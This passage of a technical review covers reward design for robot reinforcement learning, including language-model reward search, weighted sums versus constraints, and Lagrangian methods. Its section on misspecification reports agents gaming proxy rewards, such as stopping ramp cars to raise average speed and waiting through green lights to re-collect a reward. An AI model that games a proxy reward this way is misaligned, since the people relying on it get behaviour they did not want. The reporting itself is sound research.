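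Testing candidate rewards is still the most time-consuming part of tuning. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) note in *Beyond Scripted Search* that each test means training a policy with the candidate reward, which takes hours, so a full search takes hundreds of hours. When they examined searches run with an existing method, they found that 77 per cent of 684 candidates neither beat the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt to the language model. Their own system records every attempt, including the failures, and lets the language model look through the record before writing the next batch of candidates. On ten simulated tasks for pairs of robot hands, it raised the average success rate by about 30 per cent over earlier methods with the same number of trials.

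A person still has to define success. Li, Tan and Wang score every candidate reward with a fixed measure that the language model can't alter, and they train every candidate with the same published algorithm and settings. This makes the comparison fair, but Booth and colleagues found overfitting under the same condition. A search that tries hundreds of rewards with one algorithm has more chances to overfit than a person who tries four. Booth and colleagues suggest that automated methods should search for the reward and the algorithm's settings together.

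*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work by using several language-model agents to build the simulated task, write the reward, train policies in parallel, and examine videos as well as scores. HARBOR was compared with two earlier systems, Eureka and REvolve, using the same language model and the same amount of time. HARBOR's policy succeeded at stacking cubes 88.5 per cent of the time, while the others never did. On placing an object in a drawer, HARBOR succeeded 94 per cent of the time, REvolve 36 per cent and Eureka 0. The team credits rules of thumb that people had written in advance and the videos, which revealed failures such as hitting the drawer. For stacking, the rules included rewarding each stage only after the robot completes the one before.

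HARBOR took four hours to design the stacking reward the first time and 30 minutes the second time, when it had notes from the first attempt. If a stage keeps failing its checks, the system asks the user to step in. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that coding agents still have to work out what went wrong after a failed evaluation. A low success rate looks the same whether the weights are wrong, a term is missing or learning has stalled.

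Some systems use a language model to write the reward but set its numbers another way. In *InterEvolve* (2026), the model writes the structure of a reward for a humanoid and a numerical search sets the constants. Each round takes one or two minutes of the model's time and 16 to 34 minutes of simulation, so a faster language model would save very little time. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) has language models propose rules for how a robot should move, with the limits left blank. The system then sets the limits from recorded expert movements and drops any rule that the experts regularly break. This approach needs good recordings and has so far worked only in simulation.

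*MAPL* (2026) replaces hand-written reward terms with learned ones. A language model compares examples of a legged robot's behaviour on one objective at a time, and the system learns a separate reward from each set of comparisons. The resulting policies matched or outperformed policies trained on expert-designed rewards. But the system combines the learned rewards in a weighted sum, so the weights still determine how it trades one objective against another.

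None of these systems removes the trial-and-error loop. They write candidates faster, run more of them at once and keep better records, but training or simulation takes as long as it did before. They may also make it easier to skip having a person watch the robot and notice things that no metric covers.

### When changing the reward is legitimate

Knox and colleagues object to trial-and-error design on principle as well as for practical reasons. They argue that the reward is supposed to define the problem, and that, with two exceptions, an engineer shouldn't change the problem to suit one attempt at solving it.

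An engineer may freely tune a shaping reward if it is separate from the true reward. Shaping is part of the solution, so it can reasonably differ between algorithms. For this reason, Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the algorithm.

An engineer may also change the true reward after watching the agent and realizing that they had described the task wrongly. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's penalty for joints at their limits is an example, because the designers would want to protect the joints whichever algorithm trained the robot. Permanently lowering a collision penalty because an agent early in training doesn't drive doesn't qualify, since the change responds only to the agent's difficulty in learning.

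The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart in practice because most designers keep everything in one formula. According to Knox's slides, eight of the driving papers the team studied closely used shaping rewards, and none explicitly separated them from the true reward.

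## Why weights that worked stop working

Engineers who have tuned a set of weights often have to tune them again when they change the robot, the algorithm or the amount of training. Some researchers conclude that a weighted sum is a brittle way to specify what a robot should do. Their argument rests on three claims:

- Designers often want to keep a quantity within a limit, but a weight only sets a rate of exchange.
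- A small change in a weight can switch the best behaviour from one extreme to another.
- The right weight depends on the robot, the task, the learning algorithm and the length of training.

All three are true in some cases. The most serious objection is a theorem that, under fairly mild conditions, some set of weights gives the same best return as a set of limits would.

### A weight doesn't set a limit

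Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025) that engineers shouldn't use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They write about deep learning in general, but robots have such requirements too, such as a motor's maximum temperature. With a penalty, the agent can violate the requirement to gain other rewards, and the engineer sets the resulting level only indirectly, through the weight.

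The Minitaur robot, for example, used anywhere from 104 to 251 watts with the same coefficient on power, depending on its target speed. An engineer with a limit of 150 watts couldn't have told from the coefficient whether the robot would stay within that limit.

In one test, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54 per cent or less, and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. The weight that came closest to 70 per cent met the requirement with an accuracy of 74 per cent, although an accuracy of 84 per cent was possible with the average at exactly 70 per cent. They acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might have hit the target, but each extra weight requires another training run.

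Accountability is another concern. An engineer who raises a force limit from 50 to 80 newtons has openly relaxed it. Halving the weight on a force penalty may have the same effect, but it looks like ordinary tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. Most of the penalties in the Unitree table are of this kind. For example, nobody knows the largest acceptable squared joint acceleration. A designer can also apply a penalty only above a threshold, like the one on foot forces above 500 newtons, but the agent can still accept more force in exchange for other rewards.

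### Three policies and one weight

Suppose a robot can choose from only three policies. Each has a task reward and a penalty, such as one for heat in the motors, and its score is the task reward minus the penalty times a weight w.

| Policy | Task reward | Cost | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Compromise | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
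| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who can accept a cost of at most 5 would choose the compromise, but no weight selects it. It scores higher than sprinting only if 4 − 5w > 10 − 10w, which means w > 1.2, and higher than staying put only if w < 0.8. Sprinting is best for every weight below 1 and staying put for every weight above 1, so raising w from 0.99 to 1.01 switches the robot from sprinting to staying put.

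The jump happens because each policy's score, plotted against w, is a straight line, and the best policy switches where two lines cross. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term convex hull for the policies that are best for at least one weight. In its example, a mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, another mineral, or some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two clients, but if that site has less to mine overall, it isn't the best choice at any pair of prices.

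Some weight would select a slightly better compromise, but it might have to be very precise. If the compromise earned 6 at a cost of 5, any w between 0.8 and 1.2 would select it. If it earned 5.1 at the same cost, w would have to be between 0.98 and 1.02.

Having many intermediate options doesn't always help. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a single number x can take any value from 0 to π/2. The aim is to make cos(x) small while keeping sin(x) below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where cos(x) ≈ 0.87. A weighted sum instead minimises

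cos(x) + c sin(x)

If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where cos(x) is largest. Near x = 0, a small increase in x raises the penalty quickly but barely lowers cos(x), so if any increase is worthwhile, increasing x to π/2 is better still.

Real robots don't always behave like this. As Aractingi and colleagues raised the weight on power, Solo12 kept walking and its power use fell gradually. The Minitaur did jump from a fast gait to standing still, but it stood still because learning had stalled. A moderate walk would have scored higher than either behaviour for any power coefficient between about 0.0011 and 0.0038.

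### Tossing a coin between the extremes

One objection to the three-policy example is that a designer who cares only about averages has no reason to want the compromise. If the robot tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to sprint or stay put, it averages a task reward of 5 and a cost of 5. The compromise has the same cost, but its task reward is 1 lower.

According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), if policies can choose actions at random, the average returns they can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents. Weighted sums can then find every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states that if the agent can mix policies, those found by weighted sums are enough to build a best policy for any preference that rises with each objective.

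An agent can mix actions without choosing randomly. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* adapts White's 1982 example, in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. An agent that alternates between the first two actions averages about 1.5 on each objective, compared with 1 for always taking the third. With discounting, alternating is better on both objectives whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

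But the designer didn't want a robot that is reckless in half its runs and stays still in the other half. Every sprint has a cost of 10, twice the acceptable amount, and if a sprint burns out the motor, an idle run afterwards doesn't repair it. The survey similarly notes that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

Mixing is acceptable when only the average across runs matters. The coin toss is better for a fleet's electricity bill, for example, but heat that can destroy a motor must stay within the limit on every run, so the average is the wrong measure.

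Changing the cost term can fix this. Suppose the cost is 1 for any run that exceeds the heat limit and 0 for any other run. Sprinting then scores 10 − w, the compromise scores 4 and staying put scores 0. The compromise scores highest for any weight above 6, and mixing in some sprints only lowers the score. The weighted sum was therefore only partly at fault in the original example. However, the new term requires the policy to know how much heat has built up, and a single penalty for crossing the limit gives less guidance during training than a cost at every step.

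### When some weight is as good as a limit

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, compared limits and weights for reinforcement learning in general. They start from a problem with limits:

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for every i

Here V₀(π) is the average discounted return that policy π earns on the task, Vᵢ(π) is its return on another reward, and cᵢ is the lowest acceptable level. (A cap on a cost is a minimum on its negative.) The limits can be moved into the objective:

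V₀(π) + Σ λᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ)

Each Lagrange multiplier λᵢ acts as a weight. The levels cᵢ are constants, so once the multipliers are fixed, the best policy for this expression is also the best policy for a weighted sum.

For any multipliers that aren't negative, the maximum of the second expression is at least as high as the best return in the first problem, because a policy that respects the limits only gains from the added terms. The duality gap is the difference that remains after choosing the multipliers that make this maximum as low as possible. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if:

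- all the rewards are bounded
- at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition
- policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities

The proof uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Each return is an average of the rewards, weighted by these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a blend of theirs, so its returns are the same blend. The set of achievable returns therefore has none of the dents that put the compromise out of reach.

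In the three-policy example with a cost limit of 5, the values of the second expression are 10 − 5λ for sprinting, 4 for the compromise and 5λ for staying put. The largest of the three is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 5. The coin toss also earns a task reward of 5, so the gap is zero. If the agent can't choose at random, the best policy within the limit earns 4 and the gap is 1.

A neural network can't represent every possible policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network comes close. If its action probabilities are within ε of those of any desired policy, the shares of time differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at a discount factor γ of 0.99.

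The strongest objection to the brittleness argument is that weights and limits may lead to the same set of trade-offs. If they do, the problem may be finding the right weights and keeping them right, rather than what a weighted sum can express. Paternain and colleagues write that the link between a weight and the resulting level isn't straightforward, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

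Two years later, the same four researchers described a further difficulty in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In their example, an agent patrols two regions connected by a base. At each step in a region, it can stay or return to the base, and from the base it must go to one of the regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent meets these requirements exactly if it tosses a coin to choose between its two available moves.

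Suppose each step at the base earns 1, and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If either is above 1, the best policy is to stay forever in the region with the larger weight. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns 1 per step, so the reward doesn't favor the correct policy over any other.

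The sprinting robot has the same problem at w = 1, where sprinting, staying put and tossing a coin all score 0. A zero gap means the right weights give the correct optimal value, and the policy the designer wants is one of those that achieve it. Training with those weights can find that policy if no other policy ties with it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread, because a weighted sum always has a best policy that never chooses at random, while problems with limits often require random choice.

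The theorem also applies to one robot in one environment. Suppose better motors reduce the cost of sprinting from 10 to 9. The weight w at which the best policy switches then rises from 1 to 10/9, or about 1.11. At w = 1.05, the new motors change the best policy from staying put to sprinting.

### Wrong weights and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied what happens to a flawed reward as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed rewards, called proxies, for four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents with a separate true reward.

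They divided the flaws into three types, which their traffic simulations illustrate. The true reward there favours short commutes and gentle acceleration.

- Misweighting means measuring the right things but giving them the wrong importance, such as penalising acceleration too lightly.
- An ontological error means using a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time.
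- A scope error means measuring only part of the system, such as speeds near a junction.

In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the traffic, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping them raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it made the average commute longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

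Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. They varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

| Type of flaw | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only one misweighting caused an abrupt drop: too small a penalty for changing lanes. Penalising acceleration too lightly caused no drop, and neither did the wrong weights in the pandemic and Riverraid simulations. The study found drops in five of nine cases overall, but most of them came from rewards that measured the wrong thing, so the results support the brittleness argument less strongly than that total suggests.

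The three-policy example shows how a wrong weight can cause a sudden drop in the true score. Suppose the right weight is 1.1 and the designer uses 0.9. An agent that hasn't learned to sprint stays put and scores 0 on both rewards, so the designer can't tell from its scores that the weight is wrong. Once the agent can sprint, its proxy score rises to 1 and its true score falls to −1.

Longer training can have a similar effect. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did no harm. With longer training, though, the agent's true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell, so an engineer who stopped early would have thought the weights were fine.

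A check on early policies might not reveal the problem either. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation both early in training and at the end, yet agents still gained proxy reward while losing true reward. The researchers deliberately built the flaws into these rewards, so the experiments can't show how often engineers make such mistakes.

### A driving reward that failed with larger batches

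Later work on driving found a failure caused by the scale of training alone. Jaeger and colleagues compared their simple reward, based on the share of the route completed, with the reward of Roach, a widely used CARLA agent from 2021. Roach's reward sums several terms, including speed, position and orientation. They trained agents on each reward with PPO and varied the mini-batch size, the number of samples used for each update. The driving score starts from the percentage of the route completed and drops with every infraction.

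| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. With the larger batch, the agent trained on Roach's reward didn't drive at all on many routes. A stationary car still collected the rewards for position and orientation. By the end of training, the agent had started to accelerate but couldn't yet steer.

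Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches average out random variation in the updates that might otherwise have helped the agent escape a local optimum. The weights were the same in both columns, and the car trained with the smaller batch drove. So this looks like stalled learning, to which the weights contributed only by making standing still rewarding enough for training to get stuck there.

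Training was sensitive to the learning rate as well as the batch size. Roach's score fell from 22 to 2 when it was trained with a learning rate 25 times higher and its other settings unchanged.

Roach's reward function also had a loophole. It rewarded the car for standing still at a red light, and CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward again on the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

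The route-completion reward did worse than Roach's with the smaller batch, so its simplicity alone wasn't an advantage. The benefit appeared at scale, where an agent trained on 300 million samples with a mini-batch of 16,384 scored 64, compared with 31 for a similar agent trained on 10 million samples.

### Changing the algorithm or the robot

Booth and colleagues' gridworld experiments suggested that a reward tuned for one algorithm may not suit another. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with a reward tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural walk, but FastTD3, a faster algorithm that reuses stored experience, produced abrupt arm movements that made the policy unusable on a real robot.

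The original reward worked with PPO but not with FastTD3. The team strengthened the penalties, and FastTD3 then learned a smooth gait. With the new reward, however, PPO learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

The evidence is pictures of the four gaits, with no measurements of smoothness or comparison of returns. If both algorithms found the best policy for the same reward, their gaits would score the same, and any difference in style would be one that the reward hardly distinguished. Otherwise, at least one algorithm failed to find the best policy. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Seo and colleagues warn that return may not capture whether a policy is useful in practice.

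Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested a tenfold increase in a penalty, which an engineer can offset by dividing the penalty's weight by ten. An engineer has no such formula for adjusting the weights after a change of algorithm.

Sabatini and colleagues provide the best evidence against the claim that a new algorithm needs new weights. Their version of Soft Actor-Critic matched PPO's reward on seven legged robots without any change to the reward functions. They changed the algorithm in three main ways:

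- It begins with small movements around the robot's normal pose, within bounds set by the joint limits.
- It no longer treats reaching the time limit as a failure, which had wrongly told it that no further reward was possible.
- It learns from rewards over five steps at a time, so that information about later rewards spreads faster.

These results suggest that engineers sometimes change the reward to make up for a fault in the algorithm. But an algorithm can match PPO's reward without matching its gait. Sabatini and colleagues found that high rewards didn't always come with natural movement on some tasks, particularly walking with the G1, the same robot that swung its arms under FastTD3. They suggest revisiting the reward.

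Their reward tables also show how weights vary between robots. The three small Unitree quadrupeds share one set. ANYmal's weight on time in the air is 0.125, compared with 0.01 for those three, and its reward has an extra penalty for unwanted contact. The weight on following a turning command is 1.0 for the H1 humanoid and 2.0 for the G1 humanoid. The shared set shows that weights can carry over between similar machines, but it's unclear whether the robots with different weights need them, because nobody reports training one with another's.

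Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, tried to make rewards easier to reuse by shortening them. They write that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, which makes tuning difficult and training brittle. Their reward has fewer than ten, with a penalty curriculum tied to how long the robot stays up. They aimed to use nearly the same terms on two humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, and with three algorithms, FastTD3, PPO and a fast version of Soft Actor-Critic.

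Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best, so a reward with 20 terms has 19 independent ratios to tune, and one with nine terms has eight. Seo and colleagues' short reward worked on both robots, and they ran policies on the real machines. PPO still struggled when the simulation pushed the robots every one to three seconds, but the other two algorithms handled this. They also changed many of the algorithms' settings and didn't train a 20-term reward for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having fewer terms.

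## Constraints and self-adjusting weights in place of fixed ones

An engineer can set a limit and let the training algorithm find the weight that enforces it, instead of choosing the weight by hand. With a limit on motor heat, for example, extra speed can no longer make up for overheated motors. But the agent can still sacrifice anything that has no limit, or give up the task to stay within the limits.

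### How a Lagrange multiplier adapts

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the return while keeping each expected cost C, such as the energy used in an episode, at or below a limit d. The most common method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ as the weight on each cost. The algorithm improves the policy a little with the current multipliers, then updates each multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + β(C − d))

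The step size β sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used this method to limit the energy use of BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall. The multiplier starts at 0, β is 0.001, and the limit is 60 joules for 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 m/s. Suppose the untrained robot uses 100 joules. The first update is then

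0 + 0.001 × (100 − 60) = 0.04

Each joule now subtracts 0.04 from the return. If the robot next uses 80 joules, the multiplier rises to 0.06, and if it then uses 50, the multiplier falls to 0.05. (Huang and colleagues' optimiser rescales each step, so their real multipliers follow different numbers.)

The robot was also trained with nine fixed weights on energy, from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights didn't reduce energy use, and high ones made the robot fall often. With the self-adjusting multiplier, the robot met the 60-joule limit and kept walking. On the real robot, the policy trained with the multiplier used less than half as much energy as the one trained with a fixed weight.

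Part of the advantage may come from timing, because a multiplier that starts at zero and rises works like a penalty curriculum. Gradually introducing a fixed weight might have narrowed the gap.

### Three reward terms and eleven constraints

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) replaced most of a reward function for walking with constraints. They kept three reward terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions. Eleven constraints covered everything else, including joint limits, body contact, foot clearance, gait pattern and symmetry.

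The researchers trained six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They changed only one of the three reward coefficients, the one on torque, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.03 before an automatic correction for the robot's mass. They also changed several limits. The minimum foot clearance was 5 cm for small robots, 7 cm for larger quadrupeds and 15 cm for Atlas. They set the range of Atlas's hip joints after watching online videos of the robot.

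The engineers still had to adjust each robot's settings, but they could work out many of them from its size or motor specifications. Kim and colleagues write that conventional reward tuning often takes several months. They give no measurements for this, though they report a small comparison of the two processes.

In that comparison, an engineer started with a robot that moved forward but scraped its body, slipped and used the wrong gait. Fixing these problems with reward terms took nine rounds of training. The engineer raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000, and a weight of 10,000 on slipping reduced slipping but also lowered the reward for speed from 0.96 to 0.78. With constraints, the engineer needed three rounds, one for each problem, and the final robot earned slightly more for speed and slipped slightly less. This is a single example run by the method's inventors,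 so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

The team also compared their method with a conventional twelve-term reward they had carefully tuned for the quadruped Raibo. Raibo itself followed commands better with the tuned reward.

| Training method | Robot | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve tuned reward terms | Raibo | 0.359 |
| Constraints, squared-error tracking term | Raibo | 0.498 |
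| Constraints, exponential tracking kernel | Raibo | 0.367 |
| Constraints, exponential tracking kernel | ANYmal C | 0.547 |

Most of the gap on Raibo came from the shape of the tracking term. When the constrained method used the same kind of kernel as the tuned reward, the two performed almost equally.

The constraints helped more when Kim and colleagues moved both set-ups, without retuning, to ANYmal C, which weighs twice as much as Raibo and has different legs. The robot trained on the twelve-term reward followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions, because the penalty for doing so was now too small relative to the other terms. The constrained robot walked well in the same style as Raibo, but its tracking error was about 50% higher than Raibo's, as the last two rows show.

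### Stopping at a limit or short of it

Kim and colleagues used a logarithmic barrier instead of Lagrange multipliers. For each constraint, they added this term to the return:

log(d − C)/t

The term falls steeply as the cost C approaches the limit d. Its slope has magnitude 1/(t(d − C)), which acts as a weight that grows as the margin d − C shrinks. With t = 100, a margin of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.1, and a margin of 0.01 gives a weight of 1.

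This kept most costs well below their limits. Raibo's feet slid at an average of 0.15 m/s, below the limit of 0.2. Another method, P3O, which penalises a cost only when it exceeds its limit, ended at exactly 0.2. A Lagrange multiplier also tends to bring a cost to its limit, because the multiplier keeps falling while the cost is below the limit. A policy that is exactly at a limit in simulation has no margin for a more slippery real floor, so an engineer should set the limit below the level that would cause harm.

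The barrier needs tuning too. With t = 10, the robots kept wide margins but earned less task reward, and with t = 1,000 they broke some limits. However, t = 100 worked for all seven robots.

### Violations that put future reward at risk

*CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method used in *SoloParkour*. When a robot breaks a limit, the learning algorithm treats the episode as if it had ended with probability δ, although the simulation continues. The algorithm multiplies all reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ.

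For each constraint, the probability grows with the size of the violation:

δ = p × (violation ÷ largest recent violation)

If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the highest δ counts. The engineer chooses p, the maximum value of δ, and the largest recent violation is tracked as a moving average. Suppose a joint on Solo12 uses 3.5 newton-metres against a limit of 3, the largest recent violation is 1 newton-metre, and p = 0.25. The joint is 0.5 newton-metres over its limit, so δ = 0.25 × 0.5/1 = 0.125, and the robot loses 12.5% of its expected future reward. A skilled robot whose expected future reward is 50 loses 6.25, while a beginner whose expected future reward is 4 loses 0.5. The penalty therefore grows as the robot improves, without a schedule.

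Because only the highest δ counts, a robot that is already breaking one limit badly loses nothing more by breaking another slightly, so it can still trade one constraint against another.

The team used more than 60 constraint terms. On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for their version of P3O, and earned more tracking reward. When they set p to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot is nearly always breaking some limit and so it never received any reward.

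On a real obstacle course, the choice of limits mattered as much as the method.

| Version | Average success | Success on stairs taken sideways | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Speed tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| Style limits enforced on all terrain | 34.4% | 40.0% | 3.7% |

In the first version, the robot often would not climb the stairs sideways. The trade-off between doing the task and avoiding penalties remained even without fixed penalty weights. Turning the speed command into another constraint made the robot climb more readily, but it also exceeded the torque limit more often. In the last version, the robot had to keep its body level everywhere, which is incompatible with climbing. Chane-Sane and colleagues didn't compare any of these versions with a tuned weighted sum.

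### Training with no reward at all

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) removed the reward entirely. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from random starting poses. They wrote the task as a list of conditions:

- Each hip must finish within 0.001 radians of its target angle, and each knee within 0.001 m of its target position.
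- The robot must not fall over.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- Its hips must not turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- It must finish level.

Lagrange multipliers then weighted these conditions. The multiplier for falling settled early, once the robot had learned not to fall. The multiplier for keeping the body level rose until the middle of training and then declined.

With only the first two conditions, the robot stood up in simulation, while five hand-designed rewards all failed. Ishihara and colleagues do not rule out that another reward could work. The algorithm also mattered, because CaT and a Lagrangian version of PPO failed with the same constraints that their own algorithm could learn from. The real robot stood up from all 19 poses they tried.

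Their tests of different lists of conditions show that a quantity without a limit could get worse when another was limited. The average peak hip speed rose from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second after the team added the condition on floor contact, then fell to 1.1 when they added the speed condition. The final pose became slightly less accurate as the list grew, with its score falling from 0.925 to 0.896.

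A list of conditions can't express a goal such as walking as fast as possible. For such goals, Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward. *LoComposition* (2026) takes this approach for quadrupeds, using limits for safe operation and an energy term to guide the choice of gait.

### Weights that change during each stride

A Lagrange multiplier may need many updates to rise from zero to a useful size, and the robot can exceed its limits in the meantime. This does little harm in a simulator but could destroy a heavy robot that is learning in the real world. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) introduces ROGER, which recalculates the reward weights at every time step based on how close the robot usually comes to its limits at that point in its stride.

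Their reward combines forward speed with penalties for sideways tilt (roll) and forward or backward tilt (pitch). Each estimated tilt is divided by its limit and squared. The sum of the squares, up to a maximum of 1, is the share of the weight given to the penalties, and the rest goes to speed. If the limit is 0.2 radians and the estimates are 0.1 for roll and 0.05 for pitch, the weights are

- roll: (0.1/0.2)² = 0.25
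- pitch: (0.05/0.2)² ≈ 0.06
- speed: 1 − 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.69

At a roll of 0.2 radians, the weight on speed falls to zero. The estimates allow for three standard deviations of variation, so the weights adjust before a typical stride reaches the limit.

One comparison tested several methods on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg quadruped. When trained on speed alone, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, with an estimated violation probability of 0.85.

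| Training method | Violations during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward alone | Estimated probability 0.85 | 0.6 m/s |
| Fixed penalty chosen by grid search | 3 in 25,000 steps | 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO, which stops pursuing reward when a limit is broken | 0 in 25,000 steps | 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

A well-chosen fixed penalty was therefore nearly as safe as ROGER, and the counts are too small to separate the two with confidence. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong put ROGER's advantage in speed at 50 per cent, but by their figures the robot was twice as fast with ROGER.

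One likely reason is that the fixed penalty grows in proportion to the tilt, so it also discourages small, harmless tilts. Under ROGER, a tilt of a tenth of the limit moves only 1 per cent of the weight away from speed. But the penalty's shape doesn't explain everything, since fixed penalties that applied mainly near the limit had estimated violation probabilities between 0.16 and 0.60. A Lagrangian method did better, at 0.02, but still let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees.

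The real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. ROGER suits penalties, such as the one for tilt, that can be close to zero when the robot performs well. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which is much less stable, ROGER improved on the default weights but couldn't guarantee that the robot stayed upright.

Other methods adjust only some of the reward's weights. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method for learning natural gaits that adjusts the weight on effort during training but leaves the engineer to set four others.

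### What a limit still permits

Most of these methods limit an expected value, which only loosely constrains any single moment. BRUCE's limit of 60 joules in 24 seconds allows an average of 2.5 watts, but it also allows 10 watts for six seconds and none for the other 18, and 10 watts might be too much for a small motor.

Kim and colleagues limit how often a joint exceeds its torque range, instead of limiting average torque. They allow 2.5 per cent of readings to exceed the range, because a limit of zero is hard to satisfy when the policy and the simulation are partly random. With 12 joints and 100 decisions a second, that permits 30 such readings a second. In 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the physical Raibo robot exceeded its torque range in 0.2 per cent of readings, or two or three a second.

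Engineers can leave out a limit, just as they can leave out a reward term. When Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo12 for parkour, the robot stayed within its motor limits but probably drew more current than its batteries could safely supply. Neither the simulation nor the constraints included battery current, and the experiments seem to have damaged the batteries.

Choosing the limits also takes work. Huang and colleagues searched for BRUCE's energy limit by training with different values, and each search took about four hours. They needed different limits for different speeds, 70 joules at 0.15 m/s and 80 joules at 0.2 m/s. They also found that training converged less easily as they added constraints, although Kim and colleagues had used eleven successfully, mostly on quadrupeds. Huang and colleagues suspect that humanoids have a much smaller range of workable gaits than quadrupeds.

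A limit that is too strict can bring back the worst trades. Suppose BRUCE can't walk on less than 70 joules but has a limit of 60. With the simple update rule, each round of walking adds 0.01 to the multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising until the robot stops walking, which satisfies the limit but fails the task. If no behaviour at all satisfies the limits, the problem has no solution and the multipliers never settle. Tachyon 3's limits may have been close to impossible to satisfy. Its body still touched the floor 0.6 per cent of the time despite a limit of zero, and the multiplier for contact was still rising late in training.

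### Multipliers that overshoot

A multiplier can also swing back and forth. Take the earlier robot that does best to sprint, at a cost of 10, when the weight is below 1 and to stay put, at no cost, when it is above 1. With a limit of 5 and a step size of 0.1:

1. At λ = 0.8 the robot sprints. Its cost is 5 above the limit, so λ rises to 1.3.
2. At λ = 1.3 the robot stays put. Its cost is 5 below the limit, so λ falls back to 0.8.

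The cycle then repeats. The average cost over training is exactly 5, but a policy saved at any point either breaks the limit or does nothing. A smaller step size shrinks the swings in λ, but the robot still switches between the same two behaviours. Real training changes the policy gradually, which can weaken the effect.

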